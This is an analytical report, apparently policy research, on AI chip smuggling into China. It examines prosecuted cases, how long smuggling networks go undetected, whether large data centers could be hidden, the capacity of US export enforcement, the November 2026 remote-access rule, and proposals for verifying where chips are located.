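The ALX estimate assumes that "tens of millions" of dollars means $20 million to $90 million and that H100s cost $25,000 each. The Super Micro figure covers only the $510 million of servers from three weeks in 2025. If half of everything Company-1 bought went to China, that figure would be 30,000 to 35,000. The starting date for the Super Micro scheme comes from The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

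ALX operated for almost three years, perhaps because its shipments were small, but it might have been caught earlier. Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports* reports that a 2023 invoice for $28.4 million named a buyer in Singapore, and that a US official could not find that buyer at its address. If the invoice was for real goods, it probably accounts for a large part of ALX's sales.

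Hao Global drew attention much sooner but kept operating for a time. On February 24, 2025, agents held its boards in Atlanta. On March 14, according to Fox, it scheduled another pickup at Lenovo's distribution center, and those chips reached a New York warehouse the next day. Investigators may have let the purchases continue to identify the people behind them, though Fox does not say so. The Hong Kong logistics company that paid Hsu had allegedly been part of a smuggling conspiracy since at least November 2023, 15 months before the Atlanta stop.

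Hsu's case then stayed sealed until December 8, seven months after his arrest, KEDT reports. Anyone else buying chips the same way had no public warning before that date.

The Megaspeed case had the longest gap between suspicion and action. Nvidia kept selling to the company for about nine months after the officials saw the boxed chips. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check and interviewed an executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list the same month. The Commerce Department blacklisted it 17 months later.

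Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Bessent said other agencies had wanted the listing "for months", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. The delay probably mattered less after Nvidia's cutoff, but Nvidia's list did not legally bind other sellers.

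Singapore acted faster, charging three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* dates to 2024. By then the servers had already left for Malaysia.

These delays are long compared with the time a large buyer needs. At its average rate, Company-1 would have taken 34 to 39 months to buy 100,000 chips, somewhat longer than the 29 months between the alleged start of the scheme and the charges. But if all its servers had held B200s, it could have bought 100,000 H100e in about 16 months. Both figures assume that it diverted every server.

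### Never found, found late or stopped in time

A flow of smuggled chips can go undetected forever. Investigators can also discover it only after the chips have arrived, as allegedly happened with Earthmade, whose owner they arrested about two years after the shipments. In other cases, they stop the chips on the way, as they did in Atlanta and New Jersey.

Of the 130 B300 servers in the Taiwanese indictment, 74 allegedly entered China, so the other 56 apparently did not. Supermicro (2026) said in May that it had worked with Taiwanese authorities to prevent a diversion, possibly in the same case.

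In the known cases, far more goods by value were discovered late than were intercepted. The goods stopped in Atlanta, New Jersey and Taiwan were worth about $66 million, counting the 56 servers at a little over half a million dollars each. The goods that allegedly got through in the Hao Global, Super Micro, Earthmade and Taiwanese cases were worth about $900 million, so interceptions were about 7% of the total. The share rises to about 15% if it includes all of the roughly $100 million that officials say they kept Hsu from exporting. The true share is lower if other shipments arrived and remain undiscovered.

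A buyer in China usually needs the smuggling to go unnoticed only until the chips arrive. If it is discovered later, the buyer may lose a supplier or end up on a US blacklist, but keeps the computing power because American agents can't seize chips in China. The smuggler risks more, including prison.

### The odds of staying hidden

To see how the number of networks affects secrecy, suppose each network has a 25% chance of exposure in any year, and exposing one does not affect the others. This rate is an assumption, unrelated to Epoch AI's detection rate for chips, which is also about 25%.

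A network with a 25% annual risk of exposure has a 75% chance of staying hidden for one year and a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) of staying hidden for two. For five such networks all to stay hidden for two years, ten network-years must pass without an exposure, which has a probability of 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%.

A buyer may care more about whether any supplier is left. The chance that all five are exposed within two years is 1.6%, and on average almost three are still unexposed at the end of that period.

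| Assumed yearly risk of exposure | One network hidden for two years | All five hidden for two years | At least one of five hidden for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | More than 99.9% |
| 25% | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 76% |

At the same yearly risk of discovery, one large network is ten times as likely as five small ones to keep the whole operation secret. But the buyer has a 44% chance of losing its only supplier, compared with a less than 2% chance of losing all five small ones. A large network probably also runs a higher risk, because it places bigger orders and involves more people. If that risk is 50% a year, its chance of lasting two years falls to 25%.

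Someone would almost certainly notice part of a flow of 100,000 chips, but that would not be enough to stop the rest. Supplying that many chips through networks like Hao Global, at about 2,200 chips each, would take about 45 networks, each running for eight months. The chance that none is exposed is about 1 in 5,600, but on average only about eight would be exposed. If those eight delivered nothing, the buyer could make up the loss by starting with 55 networks.

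That conclusion depends on the networks being separate, and the known ones often weren't. The New Jersey warehouse held goods from several supply lines. After BIS detained the goods, a member of the group chat wrote "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone", but investigators got the messages. People who are caught may also identify others. Covering Katy News reports that Hsu agreed to cooperate, and EconoTimes reports that Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

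Suppose that exposing any one of the five networks always leads investigators to the other four. The chance that all five survive two years is still 6%, but the buyer now loses every supplier in the other 94% of cases. If the networks' only risk instead comes from something they share, such as a warehouse with a 25% yearly chance of discovery, all five survive the two years 56% of the time and fail together 44% of the time.

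The known cases offer only a rough check on the assumed rate. ALX, Hao Global and the Super Micro scheme ran for about six years in total before arrests ended them. That is one exposure for every two years of operation, or a risk of exposure of roughly 40% a year. The figure is probably too high for smuggling networks in general, because it leaves out networks that haven't been caught.

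## Whether the facility itself could be hidden

Even if nobody exposes the suppliers, the data center that uses their chips would probably be harder to hide. A truckload of servers looks like other freight, but a site running 100,000 Hopper chips uses as much electricity as a city and must release nearly all of it as heat.

### How much power the site would draw

Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts a chip. The chip accounts for 700 watts of that, and the rest goes to processors, memory, network cards and fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers adds 14% for switches and other equipment outside the servers. Cooling, lighting and power losses then add about 20% at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere.

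The table applies these figures to the Xinjiang and Qinghai plans and to a large facility.

| H100s or H200s | Servers alone | All computing equipment | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,500 (Yiwu) | 103 MW | 117 MW | 140–164 MW |
| 100,000 (a large facility) | 128 MW | 145 MW | 174–203 MW |
| 115,000 (all 39 projects) | 147 MW | 167 MW | 201–234 MW |

These are maximums, and a site would usually draw somewhat less. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts Seattle's average consumption at about 1,000 megawatts, so a large facility at full load would use nearly a fifth of that.

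Blackwells need less than half as much power as Hopper servers for the same computing. A 72-chip rack draws a little over 100 kilowatts and provides about 180 H100e, so 100,000 H100e would take about 560 racks and at least 56 megawatts before cooling, which is still a very large load for one site.

### What shows from outside

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators sit in rows beside it. A nearby substation converts high-voltage power for the site. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, but the cables leaving it are still visible.

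The cooling equipment is the most informative, because its size depends on how much heat the chips give off. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI calculated from the towers' size that they could remove about 210 megawatts of heat, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. A site with 100,000 Hoppers would need slightly less cooling. The method is usually less accurate, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

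Substations offer a second estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where two substations supply roughly 150 megawatts each. A large Hopper facility would need one or two substations of that size. Pictures can also contradict an owner's paperwork. xAI had been offered permits for 15 gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs taken in 2025 showed 35.

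Building a large data center leaves visible signs for years. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Epoch AI saw workers start clearing land in October 2023. It judged that the first building was running in June 2025, partly because the cooling tower fans had left colored blurs in an image of the site. The site did not reach 81,000 H100e until August 2026, almost three years after the clearing began.

A large construction workforce is another sign of such a facility. About 3,000 construction workers were at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. That site is several times larger than the Hopper facility considered here, which would probably still need hundreds of workers from several firms, any of whom might talk about it.

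Some data centers are harder to recognize. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

Watching a known site is also easier than finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without prior leads. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post, then looks for the site on a map.

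On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data center directory covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not hidden, because the directory concentrates on large, recent sites and covers the United States best. Even a large Chinese data center could be missing from the directory though no one had tried to hide it.

### The 10-megawatt threshold

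Several researchers have studied how well a government could hide a data center from other governments under a future agreement to limit AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can detect most unconcealed sites above about 10 megawatts, which it treats as equivalent to 10,000 H100e. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

They again point to the cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so such a small building with large cooling equipment stands out. At 1 megawatt, a data center can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 megawatts, it fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

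The figure of 10 megawatts is based on one small test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the test and missed all four below it. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, so the real threshold could be anywhere between 3.2 megawatts and the size of the smallest site the program recognized. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

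A large Hopper facility would draw at least 17 times the threshold, so the exact threshold matters less than deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate the maximum size of a hidden site. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. This limit is too high to help much in estimating smuggling, since it is more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips.

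Electricity records would be less useful for finding a large data center than its power use suggests, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night. The 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified average 75 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records, and China has no reason to allow it.

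### Smaller clusters and the case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it had the chips. They estimate that such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts of power, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use.

That estimate appears to cover only the servers. With Epoch AI's allowances for other equipment and cooling, 5,000 H100s would draw about 9 to 10 megawatts, close to Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold. The two papers therefore roughly agree on the size at which detection becomes unreliable.

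Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips would match a large facility if their owner could make them work together. Scher and Thiergart expect linking clusters this way to become practical for training, so they recommend tracking chips rather than buildings. They add that more than 80% of data centers' electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who started with buildings would mostly visit ones that don't do AI work. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

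The smuggling cases support that advice but also show how hard it is to follow. Hsu's chips and Company-1's servers left their makers through ordinary sales and disappeared afterward, so someone would have had to track the chips after the sale as well as count them at the factory. Nvidia has confirmed it is working on a tool to locate its chips but had not released it by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

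Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest also checking the records of companies that supply a data center's other specialized parts, which could point to a hidden site. They would combine those records with satellite and infrared images and inspections of suspect buildings. American investigators can't carry out such inspections in China.

### Data centers under the sea

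Teague and colleagues consider an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They find that power and cooling would be manageable and that maintenance would be the main obstacle, because even simple manual repairs are very hard inside a sealed underwater capsule.

Microsoft tested a much smaller underwater data center off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. Its capsule held 864 servers, which failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land, but nobody could repair failed servers until the capsule came up. The capsule contained no GPUs and drew only 240 kilowatts, while the cluster in the study would need about 150 megawatts, more than 600 times as much.

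Building an undersea cluster would also be conspicuous, because only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables it would need. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government hiding a data center would more likely put it underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where technicians could reach the machines.

### Seeing the building without knowing the chips

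Satellite images can show that a data center exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not which chips are inside. When Epoch AI has no direct information, it infers the chips from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened. This works reasonably well for Google or Microsoft but is much less reliable for smuggled chips, which a Chinese owner has little reason to disclose. Epoch AI infers that the Horinger site, which has enough power for about 117,000 H100s, uses Huawei chips.

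Documents and software have been better at identifying restricted chips in China. In the Shanghai case, reporters already knew about the building. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026), they found a serial number in a lender's filings and entered it in a public warranty database. The database listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and gave a model name that matched a 72-chip Blackwell rack.

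Lava identified B300s in China Telecom's network but did not know which building housed them. It found the chips through an Nvidia program that monitors server health and that outsiders can sometimes reach over the internet.

Pictures may be more useful in the countries that chips pass through. Company-1 allegedly bought more than 60,000 chips. Running 60,000 H100s would have required about 87 megawatts for the computing equipment and enough cooling to match. Dummy servers need no cooling because they give off no heat. Investigators could use pictures to compare a buyer's orders with the cooling equipment at its data centers, without relying on an audit that the buyer had time to prepare for. Too little cooling would be a good reason to ask where the servers were, though it would not prove diversion, since they might be in storage.

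### Whom a Chinese buyer would hide from

The Xinjiang projects became public because the companies had described them in investment approvals, tenders and filings. In April 2024, the regional government publicized its own plan for a large computing center in Urumqi, RCR Wireless reports. Local authorities in Yiwu offered free electricity quotas, according to The Decoder. A company that hid its building from those officials would have lost the free electricity and probably struggled to get a grid connection.

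State-linked lenders have also seen paperwork for restricted chips. In late 2025, one of the companies at the Shanghai site borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm wholly owned by a local government agency. Bloomberg found that the loan documents described a Blackwell server.

A buyer with this kind of official support gains little by hiding the building. Buying the chips breaks no Chinese law, and American agents can't raid the site. The studies of hidden data centers concern governments that have agreed to limits on AI and want to break them secretly. China has made no such agreement, so the difficulty of hiding a 200-megawatt site does little to stop a buyer from filling one with smuggled chips.

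The buyer has a reason to keep the chips' origin secret, because it can lose a supplier if the origin is exposed. In the Shanghai case, reporters identified the rack's manufacturer from a single serial number.

Beijing has barred state-funded data centers from using foreign AI chips, so their operators would now have to hide any smuggled chips from their own government as well, though they could still build the data center openly.

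## Whether the networks survive enforcement

Even if Chinese officials welcome a data center full of smuggled chips, its operator depends on suppliers abroad, where police can arrest them. Arrests have not ended the trade. US agents shut down Hao Global and ALX Solutions by July 2025, but C4ADS found Chinese institutions still buying restricted chips in January 2026, and by October Lava had found B300s in China Telecom's network. However, a trade can survive and still be far too small to fill a large data center.

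### Why new networks replace old ones

Smuggling can stay profitable even when officials seize a large share of the goods. In 2025 a B200 server cost about $326,000 in the United States and sold in China for roughly $150,000 more. A smuggler who buys servers with his own money gains $150,000 on each one that arrives and loses $326,000 on each one seized, so he breaks even when officials seize about 32% of them (150 / (150 + 326)). In the known cases, officials stopped between 7% and 15% of the goods by value.

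At the markup of nearly 100% on B300 servers in 2026, a smuggler could lose close to half the servers and still break even. Freight and brokers' fees lower these figures, and the calculation leaves out the risk of prison. But the defendant in what appears to be the ALX case was sentenced to only a year and a day, and Hsu bought with his customers' money, so they would have borne much of any loss.

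Replacing Hao Global takes a registered company, an office and a Chinese customer who pays in advance. Replacing Company-1 is much harder, because a buyer that size needs far more money and a more convincing front. Arrests therefore probably do more lasting damage to the big buyers that a large facility needs.

Smugglers also have a choice of routes. In the known cases, shipments went through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Taiwan and Canada, and C4ADS traced others through Vietnam and India.

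### The agency that enforces the rules

BIS has few people to investigate smuggling. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) said its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be orders of magnitude larger. The table combines his figures with the agency's total budget from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
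|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Budget of the whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |

The request would bring the whole agency to 1,077 positions. The GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024.

Congress has not yet agreed to pay for this. A Senate draft would give BIS $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The government is running largely on 2026 funding until December 11. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) notes that Democrats may prefer to postpone the final decision until they control Congress in January.

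The officials abroad matter most in countering diversion, because they carry out most end-use checks. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and that officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. If there were also 25 such officers that year, each did about 65 checks, covering all controlled exports, not just chips. At that pace, 65 officers could do about 4,200 a year.

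Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which seems to support him. However, Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip design software, accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. Fines on large, solvent companies may well cover the agents' salaries, but a front company with a vacant office has little money to pay a fine.

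Rewards for informants might do more for less money. A tip led agents to the relabeling operation in New Jersey. The Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information, though the House had not voted when *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* appeared. A fine the size of Cadence's would bring a reward of $9.5 million to $28.5 million. That might tempt someone inside a server maker, but informing on a front company with no money would earn almost nothing.

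In February 2026 a senior BIS official also encouraged Congress to extend the deadline for charging export violations from five years to ten, Mondaq reports. Under the five-year limit, prosecutors would have until October 2027 to bring charges over a shipment that ALX sent in October 2022.

### Western chips in Russia

Russia has kept importing restricted chips for years. The United States and its allies limited chip exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In July 2024 The New York Times used Russian customs data to trace nearly $4 billion of restricted chips that more than 6,000 companies had sent there since the invasion. An earlier Nikkei Asia review found that about three-quarters of large shipments of American-brand chips to Russia in 2022 came from Hong Kong or mainland China, many through small traders.

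Russian buyers paid extra to get around export controls. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies calculated that Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other customers. These goods include much besides chips, but the increase is of the same order as the markup on smuggled AI servers.

Four billion dollars is also enough to fill a large facility. Earthmade allegedly paid about $281,000 for an H100 server. At that price, $4 billion would buy about 14,000 servers, more than the 12,500 servers needed to hold 100,000 chips.

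The goods are very different, though. Many of the chips in Russian missiles and drones are ordinary parts that also go into cars and household appliances. Manufacturers sell them by the million through distributors, a useful quantity fits in a parcel, and nobody services them afterward. An arms factory can use 500 chips from 20 traders about as easily as 500 from one. On average, each company in The Times' count sent about $670,000 of chips, enough to buy two H100 servers. A buyer who tried to build a training cluster from 6,000 suppliers of that size would spend most of his time dealing with mismatched hardware.

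AI servers also come from a few companies that can match a serial number to a sale. Most of the known smuggling routes into China run through countries that want American chips for their own data centers, which gives Washington more influence there than it has in China and Hong Kong, where most of Russia's chips came through.

The Russian case is therefore good evidence that a trade in small lots can outlast years of enforcement, but much weaker evidence that smugglers could supply a buyer who needs thousands of identical servers.

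### The rule of November 2026

The US government has started to use its influence over the transit countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exports to the United Arab Emirates now need licenses too, except for deals among preapproved companies.

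Exporters to the five countries need no license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, but they must send BIS monthly reports. The required details include the companies involved and their parents, the final destination, the product, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026).

Since November, exporters have had to apply for permission to ship chips to Kuala Lumpur, so one who wants to hide the final customer must lie in an application that officials read before the goods leave. BIS also now receives sales data routinely, whereas before it had to request the data, as it did from Nvidia in the Megaspeed inquiry.

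The second part of the rule concerns chips that stay abroad. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). (The rule applies equally to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.) To find a chip's TPP, multiply the trillions of operations it performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

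2,000 × 8 = 16,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the figure of 750. The limit also equals about 300 B200s, or four 72-chip Blackwell racks. INF Tech's 32 racks in Indonesia are almost eight times the limit.

A data center company can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips among sites that share work, because BIS counts those sites as one. Unlinked sites count separately, but a Chinese company would need more than 130 of them to rent 100,000 H100e, and could not train one model across them.

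Suppliers also have to find out who a data center's customers are and who owns those customers. Holland & Knight explains that if the data center won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use. An operator that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive needs its own license. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

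### Gaps in the rule

The licenses will probably hinder large pass-through companies more than small smugglers. The group in New Jersey described its chips as adapters, and smugglers who disguise their goods don't apply for licenses. The exemption for American companies is another weak point. Hao Global and Earthmade were both American, and a similar firm could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and name it as the buyer. The monthly report would leave a record, but the servers could reach Shenzhen before anyone read it.

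The rental limit doesn't apply to computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show shoppers or viewers of short videos. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, warned on the ChinaTalk podcast that a broad reading could make this "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, which runs two of the largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company, probably ByteDance, that has a leading short-video platform.

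The rule may also be vulnerable to a court challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS once advised companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. BIS now maintains that its rules already required a license when a Chinese company was the main user of a foreign data center's chips, and it wants violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable". The dispute concerns rentals, so the license requirement for the five countries might survive even if a court struck down the rest.

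BIS (2026) said the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule firmly. Using its own model, it estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's most advanced computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

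### Enforcement in the transit countries

The rule gives other governments a reason to help. BIS threatens to impose import restrictions and new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in its export system. When officials review license applications for the five countries, they will also consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with BIS.

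In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. In November 2026, the trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Regulators could detect a warehouse of dummy servers by comparing the two figures, because it would draw far too little power for the chips its owner had declared.

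Singapore and Taiwan have brought criminal cases. In the Taiwanese case, 56 of the 130 B300 servers apparently never reached China. If so, officials stopped 43% of the shipment, which is above the break-even share calculated earlier for B200s and not far below the break-even share for B300s. One case isn't enough to show how often this happens.

US officials have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, in the packaging and sometimes inside the machines, Reuters reported in August 2025. A tracker can show where one delivery went, which is useful in court. But smugglers know about the practice. According to Reuters, a message quoted in court papers from the ALX case warned the recipient to look carefully for a tracker. Repacking servers in plain boxes, as Company-1's logistics firm allegedly did, would remove any device in the original packaging.

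### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A more durable method uses the secret key that many modern AI chips contain to prove their identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how an inspector can use this key to verify a chip's location. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the reply took.

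Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, because the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds.

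A slow reply proves much less, since the delay may come from a busy network or slow software. The test also works poorly near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a 5-millisecond reply to a server there could come from either Vietnam or China. More landmark servers help narrow the area.

The Super Micro group would have had trouble fooling this location check with the methods prosecutors describe. Dummy servers have no chips to sign a reply, and using a hair dryer to move a serial-number sticker leaves the signing key in the original chip. But the check shows only where a chip is, not whether a Chinese company is renting it.

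Location verification comes too late for chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install the software or connect the chips to a landmark server. Investigators could instead ask lawful buyers to verify every chip they have bought. Chips that could not be verified would be missing, broken or switched off. The results would show which customers had the most unverified chips and give researchers a better basis for estimating the detection rate than comparisons with tax evasion, though the checks would not recover any smuggled chips.

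### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

A US House panel has passed the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The bill would also require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

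By November 2026 the Act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval leaders needed to include it in the final text (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). It was not yet law on December 5, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. The Act's effect will depend largely on how the Commerce Department applies it, because "inventory monitoring" could mean something much weaker than a signed reply to a landmark server.

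An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is as many as a large data center holds, but at most half a percent of the tens of millions of chips that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries.

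Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers and sends data to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubins, but not Hoppers. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will check locations.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator can switch off or delete such software. If the software stops reporting, Nvidia could treat that as a warning and stop selling to the customer. This threat should deter a company that wants more chips next year, but it would do little to deter a pass-through company that plans to disappear after one big order.

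### A radio inside the chip package

Rajaraman and colleagues propose removing the operator's control by building a 5G radio, an encryption circuit and a lock into the same package as the chip. A licensed carrier, not the chip's owner, would run a private 5G cell at each approved site. An inspector would regularly send the chip a message through the cell, and a correct and prompt reply would give the chip a short "lease" to continue computing. If the replies stopped, the lease would run out and the chip would halt.

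A smuggler might try to defeat this by forwarding the signals over fiber from China to an approved cell. That adds delay, but the inspector can notice it only if honest replies all take about the same time. The longest forwarding distance that can stay hidden is

d = c × (T − T_min) ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light in fiber, T is the slowest reply the inspector accepts and T_min is the fastest honest one. In simulations of ordinary 5G, the gap between T and T_min was 39.28 milliseconds, which could hide about 3,900 kilometers. Settings designed for very short delays cut the gap to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 kilometers. When the researchers simulated the forwarding itself, ordinary 5G rejected every reply only from 2,000 kilometers, and their version did so from 300.

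The system uses leases instead of a permanent lock because an honest owner's chip still misses the time limit about once in a thousand checks. In the simulation, locking chips permanently after one miss would have disabled 11 of 20 chips belonging to honest owners. The system reports a chip only after nine misses in 1,000 checks.

All of these results come from simulations with one chip per cell, while a real site would have thousands. The design also assumes that nobody can open the package and access the key. Most importantly, it needs new hardware. The Hoppers and Blackwells already sold have no such radio and never will, so the design would not work on a facility built from today's smuggled chips.

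### Signs that enforcement is working

Arrest figures are a poor guide to whether enforcement works, because they can rise when agents work harder or when there is more smuggling to find. Indictments and arrests from BIS investigations rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, and either cause could explain the increase.

Prices in China are more useful, since a shortage should raise the markup. It was roughly 50% for B200 servers in mid-2025 and nearly 100% for B300s in 2026. The increase could reflect either effective enforcement or higher demand, and the two figures are for different chips. The November rule makes prices even harder to interpret. If Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and look for smuggled ones instead, the markup will rise even if seizures don't increase.

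A rising markup is convincing evidence that enforcement is working only if sales fall at the same time. Researchers could easily repeat Grunewald and Fist's count of online listings, but fewer listings might just mean that sellers have moved to private chats. Researchers would also need to ask brokers what they can still deliver.

For supplying a large facility, the size of individual orders matters more than the size of the total market. If brokers who once arranged 2,400 chips at a time could find only a few dozen, a large cluster would be hard to assemble, even if thousands of small sales continued. Court cases eventually reveal order sizes, but often a year or more late.

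### Whether controls only move the trade

Earlier controls moved the trade to other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of AI chips after Washington restricted sales to China. Now that exports to those countries require a license, smugglers could send more chips through Vietnam or India, or buy them inside the United States and mislabel the exports, as Hsu's network did. BIS can add countries to its list, but only after it notices that the trade has moved.

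Each move disrupts the smugglers, especially the large ones. Malaysia suited them because it has so many real data centers that an order for thousands of servers looked normal. The same order from a country with few data centers would stand out. A new pass-through company also needs time to build a record with suppliers, and newly cautious server makers may ask more questions than Super Micro's staff did.

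Such a delay does less harm if the data center is already full. If supply stopped for six months, a buyer still filling the building would fall half a year behind. A buyer already running 100,000 Hoppers would lose 4,200 to 10,200 chips to breakdowns in that time, at the 700 to 1,700 failures a month estimated earlier, and could repair many of them.

About three to six networks, each delivering as many chips a month as Hao Global did, would be enough to replace all of those failed chips. Enforcement that eliminated every large pass-through company but left small smugglers in business could therefore prevent a new facility from opening without shutting down an existing one.
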